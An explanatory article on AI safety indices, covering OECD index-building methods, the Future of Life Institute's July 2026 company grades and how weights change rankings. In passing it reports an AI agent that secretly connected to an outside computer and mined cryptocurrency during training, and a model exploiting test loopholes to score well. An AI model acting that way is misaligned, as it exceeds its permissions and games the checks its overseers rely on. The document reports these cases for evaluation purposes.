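# Composite indicators of AI safety: how they are built, disputed and used in policy

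## What is a composite indicator, and which ones score AI safety?

A composite indicator, or index, is a single score, grade or rank calculated from several measurements. For example, the Human Development Index, which the United Nations introduced in 1990, combines health, education and income into one number for each country. Researchers and advocacy groups build similar indicators for artificial intelligence. Some score the companies that develop AI systems, some score the governments that regulate AI, and some score the systems themselves.

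### Two companies, three indicators, one total

Suppose a newspaper wants to know which of two fictional AI companies, Aster and Birch, is more careful. It collects three facts about each. Every fact is an indicator, meaning a single measured or judged item.

| Indicator | Aster | Birch | Aster, 0–100 | Birch, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safety tests that outsiders carry out | 90% | 60% | 90 | 60 |
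| Days from a safety incident to a public report | 40 | 15 | 20 | 70 |
| Whistleblowing policy | public in full | public in part | 100 | 50 |

Percentages, days and a judgement about a document can't be added directly, so the newspaper first puts them on a common scale, a step called normalisation. A company that reports on the same day earns 100 points and one that takes 50 days or more earns 0, so 40 days earns 20 points and 15 days earns 70. A fully public policy earns 100, a partly public one 50, and a secret or missing one 0.

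The next step is to choose the weights, which set how much each indicator counts, and the aggregation rule, which combines the weighted scores. The usual rule is a weighted arithmetic mean. If I₁, I₂ and I₃ are the normalised scores and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights that sum to 1, the total is w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + w₃I₃. With equal weights, Aster gets (90 + 20 + 100) / 3 = 70 and Birch gets (60 + 70 + 50) / 3 = 60, so Aster ranks higher.

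Small changes in method reverse that result. If the newspaper gives prompt reporting twice the weight of each of the other two indicators, Aster drops to 57.5 and Birch rises to 62.5. If it keeps equal weights but uses a geometric mean (multiply the three scores, then take the cube root), Birch also wins, by about 59 to 56, because a geometric mean falls faster when one score is very low. Under the arithmetic mean, Aster's excellent whistleblowing policy made up for its nearly six weeks of silence after an incident. When an aggregation rule lets a high score on one indicator offset a low score on another, this property is called compensation.

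Larger indices also sort their indicators into domains, groups that each get their own score. If the last two rows of the table form a domain called "openness", both companies score 60 for it, although one is slow to admit incidents and the other withholds part of a policy. If the newspaper then weights openness and outside testing equally, Aster's score rises to 75 even though the facts haven't changed, because outside testing now counts for half of the total instead of a third.

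Had the newspaper printed the three rows side by side and stopped there, it would have published a dashboard.

### How makers build an index

The standard manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, wrote it with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. It covers comparisons of countries, but most of its advice also applies to companies and AI models. It sets out ten steps for building an indicator, and a choice at one step often limits the choices at the next.

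The first step in building a composite indicator is to decide what to measure. Makers should do this before they look at what data they can get, and should say whether they want to measure inputs, processes or outputs. The OECD's example is an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products. If the aim is to measure how well a country innovates, only the products belong in the index. An AI safety index can mix inputs and outputs in the same way. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI risks it tests for and what it will do when a risk threshold is reached. The framework is an input, and the intended output is fewer accidents.

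Next, the makers choose data. There may be no single correct set of indicators, and where the figure they want doesn't exist, they use a proxy, such as the number of employees with access to a computer instead of the number who use one. The third step is to deal with missing values. Makers can drop the incomplete cases, fill each gap with one estimate, or fill it with several estimates to show the uncertainty. This is hardest when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. For example, households with high incomes are less likely to report their incomes, and no statistical test can detect that pattern from the data alone. An AI company that ignores a questionnaire presents the same problem, because its silence may or may not mean that the answer would have been embarrassing.

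The fourth step is to check how the indicators correlate, because two closely correlated indicators may count the same thing twice. In an index of readiness for electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Under OECD guidance, a high correlation isn't automatically a reason to reduce either indicator's weight. The two might still describe different things, so someone has to judge whether they do.

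Normalisation, the fifth step, offers more options than the newspaper's:

- Ranks are immune to extreme values but lose the distances between those ranked.
- Standardised scores, which give every indicator a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, let extreme values count for more.
- The min-max method takes (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum), so that one outlier can squeeze everybody else into a narrow band.
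- Categories such as stars or grades are easy to read and throw away the differences inside each category.

The sixth step is weighting and aggregation. The OECD says that weights "are essentially value judgements", whatever statistical method produces them. Most composite indicators use equal weights, but these are also value judgements and can disguise the lack of a reason for choosing them. Alternatively, experts can distribute a fixed number of points across the indicators, though this works for at most 10 or 12 indicators because experts struggle with more.

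In an arithmetic mean, the weights set how much of a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another, though people read them as statements of importance. With equal weights in the newspaper's index, one more point for outside testing makes up for one point lost for slow reporting, whatever the starting scores. A geometric mean makes a very low score harder to offset, so weak performers tend to prefer the arithmetic mean, and under the geometric one they have more reason to improve their worst area first. If the makers believe that no amount of one thing can make up for another, neither mean is suitable. They can instead use the lowest score as the overall score, or compare those being ranked in pairs and count the indicators on which each does better.

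The seventh step tests how much the index depends on the choices made in the earlier steps. Uncertainty analysis recalculates the index under other defensible choices and reports the range of results, while sensitivity analysis identifies which choices changed them. Very few of the studies that the OECD knew of in 2008 had considered this uncertainty. Even an index that gives the same ranking under every set of weights can rest on a bad concept.

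After that, the makers break the total down to see what drives it, compare it with other measures, and decide how to present it. The OECD's running example, an index of countries' technological achievement, correlates with income per person (differences in one account for about 47% of the variation in the other), but the correlation doesn't show whether technology raises incomes or higher incomes let countries buy more technology.

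### The AI measures, by what they score

**Companies.** In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts gives nine AI developers letter grades. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how companies manage risk. Such an index can change between editions. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) had seven indicators in its current harms domain, and the July 2026 edition has nine.

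**Countries.** In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) score 135 countries and jurisdictions on the laws, institutions and practices they use to govern AI. They deduct a penalty where they find credible evidence that a government itself uses AI that poses an unacceptable risk. Safety is part of one of the index's five dimensions. Many other country rankings with "AI" in the title measure something different. In *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) compare how much AI activity 36 countries have, and let users change the weights. They give the section on responsible AI a lower weight because it relies on counts of conference submissions.

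**Models.** Here the raw material is the benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a score at the end. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from late 2025, introduced a Risk Index that averages six benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The six cover very different things:

- usefulness in answering biology questions that could serve a weapon-maker
- resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards
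- overconfidence on hard academic questions
- willingness to give false answers under pressure
- strategic deception in text-based scenarios
- deliberate harm in text adventure games

The Risk Index averages six scores equally, so a one-point drop in overconfidence cancels a one-point rise in help with virology, although it is not obvious how many points of one should offset a point of the other. The center calls the page with these results a dashboard, but the Risk Index is a composite indicator in the sense used here because it ranks models by an average.

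Other groups that test models don't combine their results into one score. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* keeps capability and safety scores separate, and singles out the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced systems, reports findings by domain in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Gray Swan, a startup, covers 17 benchmarks in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, and the figures in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* show why it matters what a score covers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time. In these attacks, instructions are hidden in material that the model processes. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on 62.8% of the scenarios that test whether a model exploits loopholes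 to score well. A single grade for Google would have to combine these results, though they come from different models on different tests.

**People's wellbeing.** None of the measures above scores the wellbeing of the people who live with AI. The Human Development Index is an older model for such a measure. An AI version would have to separate AI's effect on people's lives from everything else that affects them, which is much harder than counting policies.

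| What is scored | Publisher and measure | Unit | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | 9 AI developers | Letter grade and number, overall and for six domains |
| Companies | Stanford CRFM, Foundation Model Transparency Index | 13 AI developers | Total out of 100 |
| Companies | SaferAI, company ratings | AI developers | Rating of risk management |
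| Countries | Global Center on AI Governance, the index by Adams and colleagues | 135 countries and jurisdictions | Score out of 100, after any penalty |
| Countries | Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the tool by Fattorini and colleagues | 36 countries | Ranking with adjustable weights |
| Models | Center for AI Safety, Risk Index | Leading AI models | Average from 0 to 100, lower is safer |
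| Models | Gray Swan, Frontier Hazard Tracker, as iAfrica describes it | AI models acting as agents | Results for each benchmark |
| Models | UK AI Security Institute, Frontier AI Trends Report | Leading AI systems | Findings by domain |
| Wellbeing | United Nations, Human Development Index (a general precedent, with no AI component) | Countries | One number |

The types overlap. The Future of Life Institute includes benchmark results in the evidence it gives its panel, so models' scores can contribute to companies' scores.

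### What the publishers want the scores to do

One aim is to inform people. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) presented companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire as important new information for the public. But most of these publishers also want to change what they measure. The Future of Life Institute lists, for each company, steps that would raise future scores "with relatively modest effort", advice that only makes sense if companies care about the score. The team at Stanford CRFM says its goal is to measure transparency in order to increase it. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told reporters that he hopes for a "race to the top". These publishers are counting on reactivity, the technical term for a change in behaviour that comes from being measured.

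Lawmakers and officials are another audience. Fattorini and colleagues want to help policymakers find policies that work and see where research money should go, while Adams and colleagues press governments to turn written commitments into protections that people can enforce. Buyers of AI products are also an audience. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, says buyers could use the transparency index to ask a vendor what data trained the model, how the vendor treats the information that users enter, and what monitoring follows the launch. This seems a sensible use, partly because it starts from the indicators and not from the total score. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), a trade-press report in eWeek, warns that the grades don't certify how safely a particular model performs in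 production.

A total score is easy to use because it hides the choices that critics dispute. Scoring nine companies on 37 indicators produces 333 findings, too many for a newspaper to print or for most officials to read. With a total, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) could report in one line that Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. In a debate that the OECD recounts, "aggregators" favour totals because a bottom line attracts the press, and the press attracts policymakers. Their opponents would stop at the list of indicators, because they consider any set of weights arbitrary. The OECD, which publishes composite indexes of its own, concedes that users misread them easily and often because it is unclear how the numbers were calculated. Publishing the method helps only the people who read it.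 To check whether Aster really beat Birch, a reader would have to go back to the equal weights, the 50-day limit and the arithmetic mean, which is the work the total is meant to save.

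## How does a panel turn evidence into a company's safety grade?

A reader couldn't complete the same check on the AI Safety Index, because nobody outside the project knows what weights the reviewers used. The Future of Life Institute publishes most of the rest, including the indicators, evidence, grading scales and final scores. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July 2026, is the fourth and latest.

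### From letters to numbers and back

Seven reviewers read evidence about nine companies and give each company a letter grade in each domain they assess. The institute converts the letters into numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. A company's score in a domain is the mean of the grades from the reviewers who graded it, and its overall score is the mean of its six domain scores.

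| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66, C+ | 2.67 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28, C | 2.31 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01, C | 2.08 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32, D+ | 1.10 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
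| Z.ai | 0.88, D- | 1.12 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87, D- | 0.98 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65, F | 1.17 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47, F | 1.02 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33, F | not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The December scores come from the Future of Life Institute's page for the previous edition.

The institute appears to treat each letter's value as a minimum. Anthropic gets a C+ for its 2.66, although that score is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). The most visible inconsistency in the July report is that OpenAI has a C in the table and a C+ in the text. Under this rule, its score of 2.28 is just too low for a C+, so the C, which Axios also printed, is consistent with the other eight grades. OpenAI had a C+ in December with 2.31, so a drop of 0.03 points lowered its grade, while Google DeepMind dropped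 0.07 and kept its C.

The institute publishes only letter grades for the domains, so outsiders can't reproduce even the last step, which is averaging the six domain scores. Each letter covers a range of scores. An F, for example, is anything from 0 to just under 0.7. This is how Z.ai can rank above Alibaba Cloud, by 0.88 to 0.87, even though Alibaba Cloud has a better letter in one domain and the same letter in the other five.

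### What the reviewers read

The institute kept the previous edition's 35 indicators so that readers can follow a company over time, and added two. The risk assessment domain covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and outsiders' role in those tests. The current harms domain covers benchmark results, safeguards and real incidents. For safety frameworks, the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence but leaves the scoring to its own panel. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. The information sharing indicators range from whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models to how it lobbies on safety laws.

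The institute chose companies partly by how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, on 11 April 2026. It also considered who was still investing in leading systems, and it wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no model in the top ten that day, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued research.

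Staff then gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. On 20 April they also emailed each company a survey of 35 questions about things companies rarely publish, such as whistleblower protections and financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered the previous survey. A company that doesn't answer gives the reviewers less evidence and also does badly on one of the 37 indicators, which is whether it answered the survey.

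The institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. It calls this "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". The problem is worst in risk assessment, where most of the evidence comes from documents companies write about their own models. The index also omits some important practices. For example, it has no indicator for what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

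The evidence goes into grading sheets, one set for each domain, which the institute prints in full as an appendix. For every indicator, a sheet gives a definition, a reason for including it and the findings on each company. Some sheets also quote the European Union's code of practice for AI developers and new safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Each domain has a summary of Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary commitments and a reviewer used to American practice might mistake this for indifference. The institute tells reviewers to treat the legal material only as context and to use their own judgement.

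A company's grade can draw on evidence about several models. xAI's F, for example, is based on sheets that use Grok 4.1 for risk assessment, Grok 4.2 for protections against retraining and Grok 4.3 for the benchmarks. This is probably unavoidable when companies release new models every few months.

### The panel and its scale

Five of the seven reviewers are professors who work on AI. They are Sharon Li, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Yi Zeng and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. The other two are Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford and is new to the panel, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. The institute says it chose them for their expertise and because they had no conflicts of interest, but acknowledges that their backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

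Some panel members are severe critics of the industry. On its results page, the Future of Life Institute quotes Krueger, who calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". A harsh panel lowers every company's grade, which matters more for judging whether any company is safe enough than for comparing companies.

Reviewers grade each company against the scale at the end of each domain's sheet, which describes what an A, B, C, D or F means, rather than against the other companies. In risk assessment, an A requires state-of-the-art tests with "strong validity, reproducibility, and independent review". One of the six indicators is whether independent experts checked a company's own safety evaluations, and the sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. On that evidence, no company could get an A, however good its other tests were, and the top three each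 got a C+.

### Anthropic's sheet on current harms

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got a B- for current harms. The sheets held this evidence about it:

| Indicator | Evidence on Anthropic |
|---|---|
| HELM Safety, five tests of harmful or biased behaviour | 0.96 out of 1, third of eight companies |
| AIR-Bench, 5,694 tests of refusing improper requests | 0.86, behind Z.ai and OpenAI and level with Alibaba Cloud |
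| TrustLLM, tests of truthfulness, fairness, privacy and similar traits | 0.62 out of 1, the highest |
| The Center for AI Safety's benchmarks | 34.8, the lowest and therefore the safest |
| Protection against retraining that removes safeguards | Leading models stay private; customers can retrain only an older, smaller one |
| Watermarks on AI-generated text | None found |
| User privacy | Trains on consumers' chats unless they opt out |
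| Major safety incidents and response | A hacking campaign that used Claude; an alleged link to a deadly strike |
| Military use | Defence contracts, with two stated limits |

The first four rows are numbers, and a computer could average them. The next three are facts about policy, which the institute could turn into points as the fictional newspaper did. The last two are incidents, which are much harder to score. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to attack about thirty targets. It banned the accounts, notified the victims and published a report, which some critics found too short on detail to verify. A panel could count this as a failure, because the attackers made some progress, or as a good response. The other incident is a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed 175 to 180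 people. The Washington Post's reporting suggested that Claude, as part of a US military system, may have been involved in the targeting. Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied this, and a military investigation was still open.

The reviewers then graded the evidence on a scale where a B means "Rare moderate failures; high robustness; serious harms well-controlled", and a C means occasional moderate failures, reasonable robustness and serious harms that are mostly controlled. The scale fits the benchmarks fairly well, but it doesn't mention watermarks, privacy or defence contracts, so each reviewer had to decide how much weight to give those.

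The panel's average grade for Anthropic was a B-, up from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The grade rose in the same edition that added incidents and military use, the two indicators with the most damaging evidence about the company. The published material doesn't establish why the grade rose. Newer models may have done better on the benchmarks, or reviewers may have given Anthropic credit for how it handled the incidents. The change in the panel may also have contributed.

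Meta received a D- in the same domain, where nearly half of the indicators were blank because none of the four benchmark collections had a result for its model, Muse Spark. The sheet has no rule for blanks, so one reviewer could ignore them while another counted them against the company.

Even a complete set of benchmark results would miss many harms. One reviewer told the institute that the domain is "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute agrees. It says that chatbot-related psychosis, people's growing dependence on AI for their thinking, damage to education and the concentration of power are hard to measure or to trace to one company. It thinks the domain probably understates the harm that AI does.

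### Did military contracts count for everyone?

The indicator for military use covers both how far a company supplies armed forces and how well it governs that work, so a company's record can count both for and against it. Anthropic signed a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In February 2026 it refused a contract allowing "any lawful use" of its models, and insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used only for foreign firms. A reviewer who objects to all military AI would mark Anthropic down for the agreement, while one who cares about limits might mark it up for the refusal.

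In their comments, the reviewers praise Anthropic's "good hard red lines" on issues such as domestic surveillance and criticise its "questionable military engagements". According to the institute, reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic.

The sheets had plenty of evidence about the other companies. On 28 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and it tightened the wording on surveillance after a public backlash. Google dropped its public pledge not to pursue AI for weapons in 2025. Mistral, the French developer, earns 10–15% of its revenue from defence, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says that "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business".

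Written comments were optional, so the panel may have counted these facts without mentioning them. In that case the comparison is fair and only the explanation is missing. But if reviewers considered military use only when grading Anthropic, they graded it on nine indicators and the other eight companies on eight, which a fixed weight would have prevented.

The Minab strike also appears in the evidence for both new indicators. A careful reviewer would count it once, but the procedure doesn't require it.

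### Mistakes in the evidence

Some of the report's slips are harmless. In one place the institute says there are eight companies but lists nine. It also writes that no company scored above a C- for existential safety, when the best grade in that domain is a D+.

Mistakes in the grading sheets matter more, because the reviewers used them:

- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has an average of 0.87 on HELM Safety, but the mean of its five listed scores is 0.70. One of the five, for a test of social bias, is exactly 0.00, and leaving it out gives 0.87. Most likely that test failed to run, but the sheet has no note about it.
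- On AIR-Bench the same model has an overall score of 0.77, although its four partial scores run from 0.81 to 0.85. No average can be lower than all of its parts.
- Alibaba Cloud's entry on incidents includes detailed survey answers about emergency drills and the ability to withdraw a model within 12 hours. Alibaba Cloud didn't return the survey. The answers may belong to Z.ai, which did, and which the institute praises elsewhere for its incident response.
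- In its summary of the domain, the institute attributes the phrase "without ideological constraints" to xAI's approach to military work. On the sheet, the words come from Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary.

Averaging the grades can cancel out individual errors when one reviewer is too generous and another too strict, which is the usual argument for a panel. It doesn't help when all the reviewers read the same wrong number. A reviewer who knows the benchmarks well might notice that 0.77 is impossible, but the institute doesn't say whether anyone did.

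### Why the institute leaves the weights to reviewers

The Future of Life Institute sets no weights within a domain so that experts can emphasise what they consider most critical. This discretion is useful because reviewers can judge how one piece of evidence affects another. Meta's whistleblowing policy scores reasonably well on paper, but reviewers marked the company down because it actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement, which stops people from criticising it. Under a simple weighted mean, Meta would have lost some points for its conduct but kept its points for the policy, even though the conduct makes the policy worth less.

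A case at Alibaba supports the same argument. During a training run, its ROME agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processing power to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. The company's firewall caught it, and the researchers described it in their own paper. Under a formula that subtracts points for each incident, Alibaba would lose points for reporting this, while a company that kept quiet would keep them. The reviewers gave Alibaba credit for having "properly addressed it".

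Anyone writing a formula would also have to decide in advance how many benchmark points equal a death that a lawsuit blames on a chatbot, and any number would look absurd. The reviewers make a similar trade-off when they choose a letter grade, but they never have to state it, so nobody can dispute it.

The institute concedes that this freedom is in tension with consistency across reviewers and domains. Outsiders cannot measure how serious the inconsistency is because the individual grades are confidential. For example, if one reviewer gives a company an A- and another gives it a C, the average is 2.85, the same as if they had given it a B and a B-. The published grade is a B- in both cases, although the reviewers disagree much more in the first.

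The reviewers disagreed about at least one area, governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. The institute mentions the disagreement but doesn't publish the grades behind it.

Not every reviewer graded every domain, and the institute doesn't say how many graded each one. A reviewer's grade counted for more in a domain with fewer reviewers. If five reviewers graded a domain, one of them could have raised OpenAI's overall score by about 0.03, enough for a C+, by grading the company a full letter higher in that domain, for example a B instead of a C.

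Confidentiality presumably makes it easier for academics to fail companies that they or their students may want to work with. But the institute could still publish the number of reviewers and the range of grades for each domain without naming anyone. It could also publish the reviewers' notes on how they weighted the indicators, which the grading form already invites but doesn't require.

Reviewers can decide how much each indicator matters within a domain, but all six domains count equally. A reviewer who believes that plans for controlling very powerful AI matter far more than published model instructions can't express that in the overall grade. Existential safety, with four indicators, counts as much as information sharing, with ten. If a reviewer weights the indicators within each domain equally, each indicator in existential safety makes up about 4.2% of that reviewer's contribution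 to the total, and each one in information sharing about 1.7%.

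## How far do rankings depend on the weights and the averaging?

The Future of Life Institute gives its six domains equal weights and takes an arithmetic mean. It publishes a letter grade for every company in every domain, so outsiders can try other weights and other kinds of mean. With the July 2026 grades, the top four companies keep their order under almost any reasonable weights, but the order of the next few depends on much smaller choices, including how the institute rounds.

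### Three rules for combining six scores

Let x₁ to x₆ be a company's scores in the six domains, and w₁ to w₆ the weights, which sum to 1.

| Rule | Formula | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted arithmetic mean | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ | Full: any loss can be made up, at a fixed rate |
| Weighted geometric mean | x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₆^w₆ | Partial: the lower a score falls, the more it takes to make up for it |
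| Lowest score | min(x₁, x₂, …, x₆) | None |

In an arithmetic mean, the ratio of two weights determines how much a gain in one domain can offset a loss in another. If domains 1 and 2 have weights w₁ and w₂, a one-point gain in domain 1 offsets a loss of w₁/w₂ points in domain 2. With equal weights, OpenAI could rise from a D+ (1.3) to a C+ (2.3) in existential safety, fall from a B- (2.7) to a C- (1.7) in information sharing, and keep the same total. If existential safety had twice the weight of information sharing, the same improvement would offset a two-point loss. Setting the weights therefore means deciding how much less openness to accept in exchange for a better plan for controlling very powerful AI.

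The OECD points out that a fixed rate rules out any interaction between the things being added. Its example is acidifying pollutants, which together harm plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. AI safety has interactions too, since a promise to stop work when a model reaches a dangerous threshold is worth little if the company doesn't test for that threshold. But the institute puts promises and tests in different domains and adds them up.

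A geometric mean responds to percentage changes in scores rather than changes in points. OpenAI's rise from 1.3 to 2.3 would be an increase of 77%, and with equal weights it would make up for a fall in information sharing from 2.7 to about 1.5, slightly more than one point. The arithmetic and geometric means differ more when the scores are further apart. In the OECD's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is only 2.14. The United Nations switched the Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010 to limit how far high scores can make up for low ones.

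Under the lowest-score rule, a company can raise its overall score only by improving its worst domain. This makes sense when a single failure could cause a disaster, since good documentation won't help if nobody can control the model. But the rule leaves out most of the evidence. Anthropic could drop from a B+ to a D+ in information sharing without lowering its overall score, because its lowest grade is already a D+. An error in grading the worst domain also changes the overall score by its full amount, whereas a mean would divide it by six.

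### The July 2026 grades under each rule

Recalculating the table requires converting the letter grades back to numbers. On the institute's scale, the grades from B down to D- are worth 3.0, 2.7, 2.3, 2.0, 1.7, 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7. Anthropic's arithmetic mean is (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55.

| Company | Published score | Arithmetic mean of the letters | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
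|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

All nine recalculated means are lower than the published scores, by between 0.06 and 0.31 points. Rounding domain scores down to the nearest letter would have this effect, and the institute seems to round its overall scores that way. The loss is largest for companies with several Fs, because an F covers the widest range of scores. Z.ai, with three Fs, loses 0.31 points, and Alibaba Cloud, with two, loses 0.19. This difference reverses fifth and sixth place, even though the recalculation uses the institute's own weights and averaging rule.

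Six companies get a geometric mean of zero because they all have an F for existential safety, which counts as zero and makes the whole product zero. Most of these zeros are probably artificial, since the institute would print an F even for a company whose reviewers gave it a mixture of Fs and Ds, and that company's domain score would be above 0. If each F counts as 0.35, the middle of its range, the six geometric means run from 0.99 for Meta to 0.39 for Mistral, in the same order as the arithmetic means of the letters. Adding a point to every company's score in every domain can change a geometric ranking but not an arithmetic one, so anyone using a geometric mean has to consider where the scale starts.

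Under the lowest-score rule, Anthropic and OpenAI tie at 1.3, both because of existential safety. The unrounded scores would put Anthropic ahead, because it leads every domain except risk assessment, according to the Future of Life Institute. The bottom six companies tie at 0. The rule would be a poor way to rank these companies, though it shows that each has at least one domain graded D+ or lower.

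### Where the weights make no difference

One company dominates another if it scores at least as well in every domain and better in at least one. The second company can then tie with the first but never rank above it, whatever the weights and whether the index uses an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean or the lowest score.

On the published letter grades, Anthropic dominates OpenAI, OpenAI dominates Google DeepMind and Google DeepMind dominates Meta, so no domain weights can change the order of these four. Dominance settles 31 of the 36 pairs among the nine companies. The other five pairs are Meta with Z.ai, Meta with Alibaba Cloud, and xAI with Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. In each of these, the company with the higher mean does worse in at least one domain, and the difference in current harms either runs against most of the other differences or decides which company ranks higher.

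Z.ai has a C- for current harms and Meta has a D-, so Z.ai leads by 1.0 point there. Meta leads by an average of 0.78 points in the other five domains. If current harms has weight w and the other domains share the rest equally, Z.ai ranks above Meta when 1.0 × w > 0.78 × (1 − w), or when w is above about 44%. Alibaba Cloud passes Meta at about 39%. These are large weights for one domain out of six, but someone who cares mainly about what products do to people today might accept them. This particular result calls for caution, because Meta's grade for current harms comes from a sheet with no benchmark scores in it.

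A company can match or beat another's letter grade in every domain and still have a lower underlying score in one of them. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ for risk assessment, but OpenAI's score is higher before rounding, so OpenAI would rank first if that domain had enough weight. It would need well over half of the total weight, because Anthropic has a large advantage in the other domains and OpenAI's lead in risk assessment is less than 0.4 points if the institute rounds down, which would put both scores between 2.3 and 2.7. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is even less sensitive to the weights, because it has a better letter in all six domains.

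Alibaba Cloud also matches or beats Z.ai on every letter grade, so someone who tested only the weights would think Alibaba Cloud was sure to rank higher. The published ranking puts Z.ai ahead.

Counting the domains in which each company does better, as in the OECD's pairwise method, gives yet another order. xAI beats Z.ai by two domains to one, with three ties, although its mean is lower. Z.ai leads by 1.7 points in current harms, while xAI leads by 0.7 and 0.3 in its two domains. The method ignores these margins, which protects the ranking from one extreme score but discards information about how much better one company is.

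### Equal weights, unequal effects

When six domains each have a sixth of the weight, they usually don't each have a sixth of the influence. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) explain why in *Ratings and rankings*. They imagine a university dean who scores her staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. She then measures how closely each score follows the total, using the squared correlation, which is 0 when there is no linear relationship and 1 when there is a perfect one.

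A dean might rank academics by adding their scores for publications, teaching and administration, each with a third of the weight. If the scores are unrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1, the squared correlation with the total is 0.78 for publications and 0.016 for each of the others. Teaching then hardly affects who comes first. The dean can fix this by standardising the scores so that they all vary equally. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for each of those two and 0.23 for publications, so a researcher could fairly complain that the total follows teaching almost three times as closely as research.

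The AI Safety Index shows both effects. The table below uses the letter scores again. A domain's "share of the spread" is the covariance between its weighted score and the total, divided by the variance of the total. The six shares add up to 100%.

| Domain | Weight | Share of the spread in totals | Squared correlation with the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 16.7% | 18.9% | 0.89 |
| Current harms | 16.7% | 14.6% | 0.67 |
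| Safety frameworks | 16.7% | 17.5% | 0.92 |
| Existential safety | 16.7% | 10.7% | 0.90 |
| Governance and accountability | 16.7% | 19.8% | 0.94 |
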